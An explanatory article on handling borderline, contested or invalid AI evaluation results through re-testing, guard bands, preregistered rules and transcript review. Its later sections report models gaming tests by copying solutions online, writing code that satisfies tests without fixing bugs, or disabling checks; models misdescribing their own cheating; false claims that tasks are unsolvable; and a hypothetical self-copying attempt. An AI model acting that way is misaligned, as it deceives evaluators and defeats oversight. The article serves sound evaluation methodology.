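# Re-testing and replay when an AI evaluation result is ambiguous

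## What makes an evaluation result ambiguous

In an AI evaluation, a tester gives an AI system a set of inputs, applies a rule to its outputs and reports a number. Developers, governments and outside testers use these numbers to judge what a model can do and how it tends to behave. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), these numbers inform decisions about whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards should go with it and what the next round of safety training should focus on.

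An evaluation score contains noise and sometimes has more serious faults. It may be so close to a decision threshold that nobody can tell which side the true value is on, or two competent people may derive different scores from the same test. Re-testing (measuring again) and replay (running a recorded test again) are ways to deal with an ambiguous result before anyone acts on it.

### From a question to a reported number

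In an invented example, a developer tests a new model on 100 software security tasks before release. Each task, called an item, has fixed inputs and a fixed success criterion. In one item, the model might have to repair a login page that lets people in with an empty password, much like an example in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

To attempt an item, a model needs a harness, which is software that writes the prompt, gives the model tools such as a file editor, carries out its tool calls and sends back the results. One attempt at one item is a trial. The harness stores a transcript of each trial, containing the inputs, outputs, tool calls and whatever the environment returned.

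A grader then decides whether the trial succeeded. For the login page, the grader can be a short program that tries an empty password. For an essay or a piece of advice, it is often a person or another language model with written criteria. The verdict can depend on what the grader checks. An agent that books flights may end by saying it made a reservation, but Anthropic defines the outcome as whether the reservation exists in the database.

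A run is one pass of the model through all 100 items, and the reading is the share of trials that succeed. The first run has 46 successes, so the reading is 46%. The limit is the reading at which a decision changes. Here it is 50%, because the developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards before release at or above that value. The first reading is below the limit, but it would be hasty to release the model on that basis alone.

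### The interval around 46%

Language models' answers vary, so a model may solve an item in one run and fail it in the next. Fixing the settings does not fully prevent this. Some variation remains even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from word choice, because of factors such as how a provider batches requests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes nine countries and the European Union, warns of this in its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*.

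A score also depends on which tasks happened to be written. Another author writing 100 tasks of the same kind would have produced a slightly easier or harder set. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this variation data noise and distinguishes it from prediction noise, which comes from variation in the model's answers to the same question.

The standard error is the usual measure of how far both can shift a result. For tasks scored pass or fail, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed success rate and n is the number of items. In the example, that is √(0.46 × 0.54 / 100), or about 5 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the half-width of a 95% confidence interval, a little under 10 points. The interval therefore runs from about 36% to about 56%, which includes the limit of 50%.

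People often misread these intervals. If the developer wrote 100 fresh tasks of the same kind, ran the model on them, computed an interval, and repeated all this many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true success rate on tasks of that kind. This adapts the definition that *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* gives for clinical studies. The 95% describes the procedure over many repetitions, so it does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the true rate lies between 36% and 56%, or that rates outside the interval have been refuted. Both misreadings are on a list that *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* takes from *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016).

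A repeat test will fall outside the first test's 95% confidence interval more than 5% of the time, because the repeat has noise of its own. *On variation and uncertainty* cites work by Cumming and colleagues in which the average from a repeat study fell inside the first study's interval in about 83% of cases. At that rate, about one in six repeat tests would fall outside the first interval even if the model had not changed.

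Bowyer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the formula needs many independent items, which evaluations rarely have, and they advise against using it with fewer than a few hundred. Their concern is justified when a model fails all 100 tasks, because the formula then gives a standard error of zero, which would amount to certainty. The choice of formula makes little difference near the middle of the scale. For 46 successes in 100, Wilson's interval, a standard alternative for small samples, runs from about 37% to 56%.

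The bigger worry is the example's assumption that the 100 tasks are unrelated. If several items share a source text or a piece of software, a model tends to get them right or wrong together, and the simple formula gives an interval that is too narrow. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the simple one.

### Noise and bias

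Noise raises a measurement in some runs and lowers it in others, so the average of many measurements approaches the true value. Averaging doesn't reduce bias, because bias shifts every measurement in the same direction.

Anthropic describes a flaw found in an audit of Terminal-Bench, a test of technical work at a computer's command line. A task could ask the model to write a script without saying where to save it, while the grader checked for the file in only one place, so a model could do everything asked of it and still fail. Suppose that five of the developer's 100 tasks have this fault. The model will tend to fail those five in every run, so the average over fifty runs will be very precise but too low.

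Bias can also inflate a model's score. The International Network lists cases where models search for a benchmark's answers online, disable the checks they are failing, or find solution files left in the test environment. Such successes are likely to recur until the loophole is closed.

A result is harder to interpret when a model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which some models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, the opposite of what one might expect if models behave better under observation. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained somewhat useful for ranking them. Bias matters more when scores are compared with a fixed limit. If it lowers every model's score by six points, their order may stay the same, but a model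 that would have passed a 50% limit can fall below it.

A confidence interval estimates how much the result would vary by chance if the evaluator repeated the same procedure, so it does not account for faults in the procedure.

### Borderline, contested and invalid readings

A reading is borderline when its interval includes the limit, as when a model scores 46% on 100 tasks and the limit is 50%. By the simple formula, any count from 41 to 59 successes on 100 tasks gives an interval that includes 50%. Running the same tasks again averages out variation in the model's answers, but only adding tasks reduces the chance error from the choice of tasks. A reading of 46% on about 600 unrelated tasks would have put the limit just outside the interval. If the model's true rate is very close to 50%, no practical amount of testing will separate the two, so the developer needs a rule for deciding when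 the result remains ambiguous.

A reading is contested when two parties, harnesses or scoring rules produce different numbers, each of which may be repeatable. Suppose a model gets three trials at every item and succeeds in 75% of trials on each. If an item counts as solved when at least one trial succeeds, the reading is about 98%. If all three must succeed, it is about 42%. The same transcripts put the model above a 50% limit under one rule and below it under the other, and re-running the test would give each party its own number again. The parties have to agree on what the limit refers to. Anthropic recommends the lenient count when one success is enough and the strict count when users need consistency. Someone worried about an attacker who can try repeatedly would presumably want the lenient count. Once the parties agree on a rule, the evaluator can re-score the stored outputs. If the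 dispute is over the harness or the data, a measurement by another team under agreed conditions is the better remedy.

Parties can agree on a score but disagree about its uncertainty. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. The second needs a wider uncertainty interval, so a difference between two models can be statistically significant for the benchmark but not for the wider universe.

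A dispute from November 2026 shows how complicated it can be to interpret a contested result. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had spent 11 weeks examining how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7. METR said its figure differed because it had included data from newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

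The figure of 1.7 is well within METR's interval, so the two estimates barely conflict statistically. The choice of analysis is a larger source of ambiguity. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. That range is wider than the confidence interval, which accounts only for chance under a single analysis.

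METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment that appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where she thought a threshold of "dramatic acceleration" had probably been crossed. Anthropic then released Mythos 5.2 without treating its autonomy threshold as triggered, and Mowshowitz objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. More benchmark runs would not resolve much of this disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted has "multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers on both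 sides are unsure how to put it together.

A result is invalid when the run did not measure what it was meant to measure. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) proposes asking what an experiment measured and what claims that supports. In an airline-booking test, Opus 4.5 used a loophole in the airline's policy to find a better solution for the customer than the test's designers had foreseen. Anthropic reports that the test recorded a failure, so that item measured whether the model's solution matched the one the designers expected. Anthropic also says that a success rate of zero over many trials more often indicates a broken task than an incapable model. The problem can also lie outside the test items, as when a provider serves the model in a degraded form or with a shorter context than its developer intended.

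The remedy is to find the fault, repair it and re-run whatever it affected. Re-running before the repair only reproduces the fault, and a narrow interval doesn't rule one out. The developer's 46% appears borderline, but until someone reads the transcripts, it could also be invalid.

### Who relies on the reading

A developer's release committee uses the score to make a decision, so which side of the limit the score falls on matters more to it than the exact value. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes a cycle of testing, fixing and more testing before a developer decides on release. Strong results in hacking or biology may lead the developer to make the model refuse certain requests from the general public. Bad behaviour may lead the developer to disclose the problem or postpone the release. If the committee in the example misreads the 46% result, it would release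 a model without safeguards that the framework requires.

Regulators have to judge a test they usually did not run. The International Network points out that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility as well as validity, so regulators have reason to check whether another team could also get 46%. Buyers use results to choose between products and to guess how a model will do on their own work. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* names business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the users of evaluation reports. These readers mostly need a claim about similar tasks, not just the ones tested, so they need the wider interval.

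The press tends to report an estimate without its interval. The Indian Express gave both for METR's estimate of 1.9, quoting the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 directly below it, but used the heading "Pace of progress has doubled". A reader who remembers only the heading won't know that 1.5 was also compatible with the data.

### The order of steps

Evaluators seldom have time to try everything, so it makes sense to start with whatever takes the least time. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra before the model's release. A standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

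Checking the run comes first because it requires only the stored transcripts and someone to read them. Re-grading scores the same outputs, so it needs no new calls to the tested model. A re-run requires a full set of model calls. Replay, which executes a recorded run again or continues it from a chosen step, can require engineers to restore the environment to its state at that point. Re-measurement by a different team usually takes the most resources, because that team needs access, time and often its own harness.

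Cost is only part of the reason for this order. If a developer responds to a 46% result by running the evaluation ten more times, and then discovers that the grader was looking for files in the wrong place, they have paid for a thousand more trials and still have to fix the grader.

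## Setting the rule before the test is run

A developer with a reading of 46% can run the test again, but if it decides whether to do so after seeing each result, it can keep going until the model passes. A model is over the limit if its true success rate is 50% or more, and a false pass is a reading below 50% from such a model. With 100 fresh tasks per run, a model with a true rate of 58% would produce a false pass in roughly 5% of runs. If the developer makes five independent runs and accepts any pass, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With ten runs it is about 40%.

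Repeated runs on the same 100 tasks aren't fully independent, because a sample that happens to be unusually easy or hard affects every run. The chance of at least one false pass in five such runs is therefore somewhat lower than 23%, but it still grows with each run.

Even one re-test causes bias if it is run only after an unwelcome reading. Suppose the model's true rate is exactly 50%. The developer accepts a first reading below 50%, but if the first reading is 50% or higher, it runs the test again and reports the second reading instead. The reported reading will then be below 50% about 71% of the time and will average 48%. The bias comes from re-testing only after unwelcome readings, so running each test more carefully would not remove it. An outside tester who hopes to show that a model is dangerous, and re-tests only after low readings, creates the same bias in the other direction.

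Evaluators can also get a preferred answer by choosing the settings. This resembles p-hacking, in which researchers try one analysis after another until one gives the result they want. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, argues that unmeasured variation from prompts and grading models makes something similar possible in AI evaluation. Messing cites work by Baumann and colleagues on text labelled by language models, where in the worst case someone choosing the model and prompt in bad faith could reverse the sign of 68% of the statistically significant effects. When Messing tried four prompt wordings on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. Still, a point or two can decide a result close to a limit, so it makes sense to fix the settings in advance too.

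### What the rule fixes

For the test of 100 tasks, the whole rule could fit on one page. The developer might write down the following:

- The limit is a 50% success rate across the tasks, for a named model version, harness, set of prompts and grader.
- Any reading from 40% to 60% triggers a re-test, whether or not the developer likes it.
- One named person, who does not report to the team that wants to release the model, may call for a re-test.
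- A re-test means four more runs on the same tasks. All four go ahead, unless the rule also sets out a statistical method for stopping early.
- The final reading is the average of all five runs, including the first, and the developer reports each run separately as well.
- A trial is invalid if the environment crashed or nobody could have solved the task as written. This applies equally to trials the model passed and trials it failed.
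- If the final reading is still undecided, the developer adds the stronger safeguards.

The numbers are illustrative, and another developer could reasonably choose different ones. The last entry is probably the most tempting to leave out, because it commits the developer to something expensive. Without it, people have to decide what happens in a doubtful case after they already know who will bear the cost.

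### Testing into compliance

Drug manufacturers faced this problem long before AI developers did. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out its approach in *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), a non-binding guidance on chemical tests of drugs. A typical specification requires a batch to contain between 90% and 110% of the labelled amount of the active ingredient. A result of 89% is out of specification, so the manufacturer has to investigate it.

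The laboratory first looks for its own mistakes. A supervisor discusses the method with the analyst, examines the raw data and checks the calculations, instruments and reference standards, if possible before anyone throws away the material used in the test. If the laboratory finds clear evidence that it made an error, it invalidates the result, replaces it with the result of a re-test and keeps the original data on file. Otherwise the manufacturer starts a full investigation, which also covers production and may include more testing.

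The FDA distinguishes retesting from resampling. Retesting uses another portion of the original sample and is often done by a second analyst at least as experienced as the first. Resampling uses other units from the batch or a new sample.

FDA inspectors had found firms that repeated a test until it passed and then disregarded the failures without scientific justification. The agency calls this "testing into compliance" and considers it unscientific. It wants firms to set the maximum number of retests in a written procedure beforehand and not change it in response to the results. The procedure also needs a point at which testing ends, and if the results are still unsatisfactory by then, the firm must reject the batch or hold it for further investigation. When nobody has found a laboratory error, passing retests do not cancel the original failure, and the firm's quality unit has to consider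 all the results together.

The FDA had already fought over re-testing in court. In 1992 the US government sued a maker of generic drugs. In *United States v. Barr Laboratories, Inc*, Judge Wolin (1993) rejected parts of both sides' positions. The government argued that a batch fails on a single failing result unless someone can invalidate that result. Wolin thought this extreme, because one bad result among a million tablets would then be enough to fail the batch.

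Barr's own procedure did not satisfy Wolin either. When a laboratory investigation of a chemical test was inconclusive, two more analysts retested the sample. If both retests passed and the average of all three results was within specification, Barr released the batch. Experts pointed out that this would let through a batch with results of 89, 91 and 91. If the instrument can't reliably distinguish 89 from 91, two passes out of three are weak evidence that the true value is above 90. Citing an FDA inspector's testimony, Wolin noted that three passes out of four or five out of six would not be enough to overcome a failure, but seven out of eight possibly would.

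He held that re-testing should begin only once an investigation is under way and can't go on indefinitely. But he thought an inflexible re-testing rule for every circumstance would be wrong, because the product's history and other tests of the batch matter as well.

Wolin ordered Barr to recall 12 of the 15 batches in dispute. In one batch, one of the first ten tablets tested contained 64.8% of the intended codeine, below the 75% minimum. Barr tested fifty more tablets, all of which passed, and released the batch. Wolin ordered its recall because the product had a history of uneven tablets and there was no reason to think the first ten were unrepresentative. He spared another batch with several bad results because Barr had investigated them thoroughly and supported its conclusions. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge Orders Drug Recall at Barr Laboratories* (1993) reported that he also refused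 to shut the company down temporarily. Later that year, the FDA added parts of the ruling to its guide for laboratory inspectors, according to the Pink Sheet's *Quality Control Lab Data Must Be Retained by Pharmaceutical Firms*.

### How far the drug rules fit AI tests

The ban on testing into compliance applies almost unchanged to AI evaluations. Rerunning a model until it scores below 50%, and then ignoring the earlier runs, is the same practice.

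The distinction between retesting and resampling applies less well to AI evaluations. Re-running the same 100 tasks resembles retesting, and writing 100 new ones resembles resampling. Wolin allowed resampling only in limited cases, such as when evidence shows that the first sample was unrepresentative. In a chemical assay, the laboratory mixes the sample so that one portion is much like another. Evaluation tasks vary widely, so an AI evaluator has a good reason to add some even when nothing was wrong with the first set. But the evaluator could keep writing sets until one gives a convenient score, so the rule should state how many new tasks will be added and who will write them.

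The FDA gives two examples of how an average can mislead, both with a specification of 90% to 110%. In the first, an initial result of 89 and retests of 90 and 91 average 90, which is within specification, but the retests tend to confirm the low initial result. In the second, results of 80, 85 and 105 also average 90, but they vary so much that the test itself may be unreliable. The FDA objects to averaging a failing result with later retests. It accepts an average as a single result if the test method specified this from the start, along with a limit on how far the individual results may differ. Before the first run, the developer can likewise define its reading as the average of five runs.

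An average makes sense when the limit is a success rate across tasks, but it is a poor choice when the limit concerns something a model should never do. If a model tries to copy itself to an outside server in one trial, fifty trials without an attempt don't make that result acceptable, much as fifty good tablets didn't make the batch with codeine acceptable.

A drug manufacturer investigates when a batch fails. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a low score counts as a pass and lets the developer release the model without extra safeguards, but many faults, such as crashed environments, also lower the score. A developer that investigated only high scores would leave most of these faults in place. High scores need checking too, because the model can raise its score by cheating. The FDA partly allows for misleading passes, since it advises caution about low results that are still within specification.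 An AI evaluator should go further and investigate scores on both sides of the limit in the same way.

### Guard bands

Metrology, the science of measurement, has a method for deciding how close to the limit is too close, which the drug rules do not specify. Its main reference is JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), from a joint committee of international measurement and standards bodies. Laboratories also use ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the global association for laboratory accreditation.

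ILAC's definitions, which the Japanese research institute AIST reproduces, distinguish a tolerance limit on the true value of a property from an acceptance limit on the measured value. The interval between the two limits is the guard band. For example, if a part may be no longer than 100 millimetres, a laboratory might accept only parts that measure 99.8 millimetres or less, which gives a guard band of 0.2 millimetres.

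The alternative, which laboratories call simple acceptance, is to compare the measurement directly with the tolerance limit. The testing company TÜV Rheinland warns that the chance of a wrong verdict can then be as high as 50% for results at or near the limit. UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, argues in *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023) that simple acceptance criteria can't define a valid decision rule on their own. An AI developer who passes a model because 46% is below the 50% limit is using simple acceptance.

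In the example, the 95% confidence interval extends about 10 points either side of the reading, so the developer can set a guard band of 10 points on each side of the limit. A reading below 40% means the model is below the limit, and a reading above 60% means it has crossed the limit. Anything from 40% to 60%, including the first reading of 46%, is undecided.

With this band, a model whose true rate is exactly 50% has just under a 2% chance of getting a clear reading in a single run. The developer still needs to limit the number of runs, because five independent attempts would raise the chance of at least one clear reading to between 8% and 9%. The band's drawback is that a model with a true rate of 45%, which is below the limit, would get an undecided reading about 86% of the time.

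The arithmetic works for AI tests as well as for metal parts, but the width of the band is harder to justify. *Statistical methods guidelines for the evaluation of conformity with specified requirements*, from the British standards body BSI, uses "uncertainty" for all the variation in a result, including variation from sampling. The simple formula behind the 10 points omits some of that variation. In two of Messing's applications, one on safety ratings and one on political text, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that also allowed for prompts, grading models and similar choices. A correction of that size would widen the example's band to between 21 and 33 points on each side, and the test would then settle very little.

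That correction is probably too large for the example. Much of the extra variation in the safety ratings came from disagreement between the language models acting as graders, which doesn't arise when a short program checks whether a login page accepts an empty password. A small pilot with different prompts and graders would show the developer how wide its own band needs to be. The developer should run the pilot on separate tasks and before the real test, so that it can't adjust the width to suit the result.

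Guard bands are also less useful once a reading falls inside one. BSI gives no rules for acting on an inconclusive result. ILAC acknowledges that no single decision rule suits every kind of test, in a passage that Hong Kong's Innovation and Technology Commission quotes. The developer still has to decide what an inconclusive result means for the release.

### Unequal costs

A symmetrical band gives equal weight to misses and false alarms. A miss is deciding that the model is below the limit when it is over it, and a false alarm is the reverse. Metrologists call the corresponding risks consumer's risk and producer's risk, and according to ISO/IEC (2012), a laboratory can choose its acceptance limits to balance the two.

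One way to do this is to compare expected costs. The developer should act, which here means adding safeguards, when

P(crossed) × cost of a miss > P(not crossed) × cost of a false alarm.

If a miss costs k times as much as a false alarm, this means acting whenever P(crossed) is greater than 1/(1 + k).

To calculate P(crossed) from a confidence interval, the developer also needs a view of which true rates were plausible before the test. If it considered all rates equally likely, a reading of 46% with a standard error of 5 points gives a probability of about 21% that the true rate is 50% or more. If closely related models had all scored around 20%, the probability would be lower.

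On the assumption that all rates were equally likely, the rule gives these cut-offs:

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Act if P(crossed) is above | Act from a reading of about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 46% |
| 10 | 9% | 43% |
| 40 | 2.4% | 40% |

So if testing has to stop after the first run, the developer should add safeguards at 46% if it thinks a miss is at least about four times as bad as a false alarm. The developer's default is to add safeguards after every undecided reading, which means adding them at 40% or above. As the last row shows, that makes sense if a miss is about forty times as bad as a false alarm.

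The range of readings that call for a re-test also changes when one kind of mistake is more harmful than the other. At a reading of 40%, the probability that the model has crossed the limit is about 2%. Suppose the developer accepts that risk when both mistakes are equally harmful, and then concludes that a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm. To keep the expected harm from a wrong "clear" verdict the same, the developer has to lower the accepted probability to about 0.2%, which moves the lower edge of the re-test band from 40% to about 36%. The upper edge stays at 60% because the harm from a false alarm has not changed. If no more testing is possible, the developer acts on readings of 43% or more.

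The weak point is the cost ratio, which nobody can measure precisely. A false alarm mostly hurts the developer, for example by delaying a release or annoying customers with refusals, while much of the harm from a miss falls on other people, so the developer has a reason to choose a low ratio. If the developer writes the ratio down in advance, outsiders can dispute it before anyone knows the result, and the developer can't quietly lower it afterwards, though the ratio may still be wrong.

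### Preregistration and its limits

Researchers in many fields preregister their studies, meaning they settle their objectives and methods before collecting data. In its 2026 guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this best practice for AI evaluation. It says evaluators should document, review and approve the planned experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before they start setting up the model for testing.

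This advice to preregister appears only in the guidance's list of terms, not among the steps in the main text. Several of those steps serve a similar purpose, though. Evaluators should specify their objectives beforehand, record every change to the prompts or settings, and label each run's logs as debugging, development or final test. If the evaluator adds the label before the run starts, nobody can later dismiss an unwelcome final run as a debugging run.

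The Network also wants evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on one set of tasks and report results from another. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning and the rest for the final evaluation. If the developer in the example kept 25 of its 100 tasks for the final evaluation, the confidence interval would extend about 20 points on either side instead of 10. A developer with so few tasks would do better to write more than to divide the ones it has.

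When evaluators find a fault, the Network asks them to consider whether it justifies re-running the affected parts and to record what they did about it. The guidance does not set a number of re-tests or a guard band, and it leaves the interpretation of results out of scope, so an evaluator could follow all of it and still have no rule for a reading of 46%.

It is unclear how many evaluators preregister, and the Network gives no figures. There is some indirect evidence that they leave themselves a lot of freedom. Messing surveyed ten benchmarks and found none that separated out the variation due to prompts and temperature. Messing also cites Singh and colleagues, who documented developers gaming a public leaderboard by trying several versions of a model and keeping the best score. A binding plan would have made this much harder.

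The main objection to fixed rules is that nobody can foresee every way a test might fail. A model might exploit a loophole no one imagined, or a provider might change how it serves the model halfway through a run. A developer who still followed the written rule would accept a result it knew to be wrong. Wolin's criticism of inflexible re-testing rules applies here too.

The FDA allows a firm to deviate from its preset rule under strict conditions. Deviations should be rare, and the firm must record and justify them. Before any additional retesting, the firm must also write a plan for the new tests and for handling the data, and its quality unit must approve that plan. An AI developer could give the power to approve such plans to someone who does not gain from an early release.

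A recorded deviation can still bias the result. If the developer looks for broken tasks only among those the model passed, and removes them, the reading will fall even if every removal is justified. The person who approves the deviation should ideally not know which way it will move the result. When that is impossible, the developer can report the reading with and without the change. Suppose the developer finds five broken tasks, all of which the model failed. Removing them raises the reading from 46 out of 100 to 46 out of 95, or about 48%. Both readings count as undecided under the original rule, so the deviation does not change what happens next.

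## Checking the run before repeating it

Under the developer's rule, a reading of 46% calls for four more runs. Before starting them, the developer should read transcripts of the first run to check whether it worked. A reviewer chooses which trials to read, sorts any problems into categories, counts the problems in each category and decides how to treat the affected trials when calculating the reading.

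Another reason to read transcripts is that a pass rate alone does not show whether better engineering would let the model solve more tasks (Wynne and Ududec, 2025, *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*).

### Which transcripts to read

The sample has to include both passes and failures. Reviewers tend to start with the failures because those seem to need explaining, but the faults that raise a score are among the passes.

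*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by staff of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), METR and other organisations, suggests sampling from each score category and then looking for oddities, such as trials that ended close to a token limit, tasks with very mixed results across attempts, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. It is also worth checking when a model solves hard tasks but fails easy ones.

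With 100 transcripts, the developer can read them all. For larger tests, *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many clean transcripts are needed to rule out a fault rate of 5%. If 5% of transcripts contain a fault and a human reader notices 80% of those faults, the reader has a 4% chance of finding a fault in each transcript. The chance of finding none in n transcripts is then 0.96ⁿ, which falls to about 5% at 75 transcripts. An automated search that detects only half the faults needs about 120 transcripts.

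A clean sample of 75 transcripts is weaker evidence against rarer faults. If 2% of transcripts were faulty, the same reader would still have about a 30% chance of finding none.

The reviewer should choose the categories before reading the runs. *Transect* (2026), which describes a tool for reviewing long agent runs, recommends this for any runs an evaluator intends to compare. Otherwise the same behaviour may count as a crash in one run and a failure in the next.

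### Crashes, timeouts and poor service

In 2024 METR published guidelines that distinguish spurious failures from real ones. A spurious failure, such as when the harness accidentally cuts off the instructions, has little to do with the model's ability and has a simple fix that works across tasks. A real failure, such as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept, has no obvious fix. Some failures fall in between. For example, a model might check every step so carefully that it uses up its token budget, but telling it to hurry could hurt its performance on other tasks.

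METR advised letting real failures stand. For a spurious failure, the evaluator could fix the problem and repeat the trial, patch it and continue from that point, or count the trial as a success. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way and called its recommendations informed guesses. Counting a crashed trial as a success seems too generous for most purposes, because the model might have failed anyway.

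Crashes and tool errors can greatly affect a score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that tool errors account for more than half of failed tasks in many agent evaluations. They also cite researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit, who raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing Python packages.

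Counting crashed trials as failures makes the score too low if the model would have solved any of those tasks. Discarding the crashed trials avoids this but assumes that the lost tasks were about as hard as the rest, which is doubtful because longer tasks leave more time for something to crash. It is usually best to fix the cause and repeat the affected trials.

The model can also cause a crash. If it deletes a file that its program needs, the trial is an ordinary failure. A timeout is also an ordinary failure if the model used the time inefficiently, but not if someone set the time limit too low by mistake.

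A degraded model is harder to detect, because each transcript may look like poor work. The reviewer has to look for patterns across trials, such as answers that all stop at the same length or a success rate that drops for a few hours. If the provider served a faulty version, the developer should repeat every trial from that period, including the passes. Repeating only the failures would give the model a second chance at those tasks while keeping any lucky successes.

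### Refusals

Refusals can be hard to spot. Dubois and colleagues had models attempt Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and noticed unexpectedly low scores. They searched the transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but the search found only a few refusals and missed many. Some models gave up and claimed the puzzle was unsolvable.

The team therefore used four labels: no refusal, partial refusal followed by real progress, indirect refusal, and persistent refusal. The partial cases matter because a model that objects at first may still solve the task.

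Wynne and Ududec audited 6,390 transcripts, in work that Mohl and colleagues cite, and found that one model refused roughly 30% of its tasks by submitting a refusal as its answer. If the model in the example had refused 30 of the 100 tasks, its 46 successes would have come from 70 real attempts, a success rate of 66%.

Whether to use 46% or 66% depends on what the reader wants to know. A buyer can reasonably count refusals as failures, because the model won't do the work. But in a test for dangerous capabilities, counting them that way can hide what the model is able to do. METR classed ethical refusals as spurious because a small amount of further training would probably remove them.

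Discarding refusals may overstate the model's ability if it refuses mostly the harder tasks. A better remedy is to repeat the refused tasks with a version of the model that does not refuse, if the developer can provide one.

### Broken tasks

Kirgis and colleagues examined the airline part of τ-Bench, where a model acts as a customer service agent that talks to a simulated customer, consults a database and must follow a written policy. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

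The team scored 13 models by the share of tasks each would pass five times out of five. The average was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% without the faulty ones. The second figure would have been 41.6% if all the reliable successes had been on sound tasks, so nearly all of them were.

One would expect this if the 25 tasks were close to impossible, but the way the team searched was also likely to raise the score. They began with tasks that almost every model failed and tasks on which more capable models did relatively worse. They also told the language models helping with the search to skip any trial that had passed. Tasks that were too easy because of a fault could therefore have stayed in, so 40.0% may be somewhat too high.

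If a task is broken, the developer should remove or repair it for every model and every run, whatever the result. If only the answer key or the grader's tests are wrong, rescoring the stored outputs may make the task usable.

### Cheating

In 2025, CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, searched its past evaluations for cheating. CAISI counts a solution as cheating if it goes against the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule or could have known better. This definition makes sense for a measurement, since an unintended solution can mislead the evaluator whatever led the model to it.

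On Cybench, GPT-5 passed three trials by looking up solutions online, and o3 passed one that way. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, o3 passed two by consulting a later version of the code, and o4-mini passed five by writing code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the bug.

CVE-Bench asks a model to attack a server through a specific vulnerability. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to send a request designed to trap the server in an endless loop. Instead, it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding. The grader only checked whether the server was down, so it recorded a success.

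People checked every successful attempt that CAISI reported, though its search may have missed others. Failed attempts, which don't inflate a score, were much more common. For example, models often tried to guess the secret string that solves a Cybench puzzle, but never succeeded. Kirgis and colleagues therefore recommend counting how often a behaviour occurs among passes and among failures before drawing conclusions about the score.

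More recent models still cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that every model it checked tried to cheat in some of its cybersecurity trials. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. That figure includes failed attempts, so it doesn't show how much cheating would have raised the score.

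A reviewer has to look at what the model did, because asking the model is not a reliable way to find out. When AISI asked models about their conduct, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning also often did not mention the cheating.

There is a reasonable argument for counting some of these trials as successes. Kirgis and colleagues discuss the objection that "a win is a win", since finding a shortcut takes ability too. Someone attacking a real server would not care whether the named vulnerability or a flood of data took it down. But copying a published solution to a puzzle shows little about how a model would do against a new target. The case for counting a shortcut is therefore strongest when the shortcut would also work outside the test.

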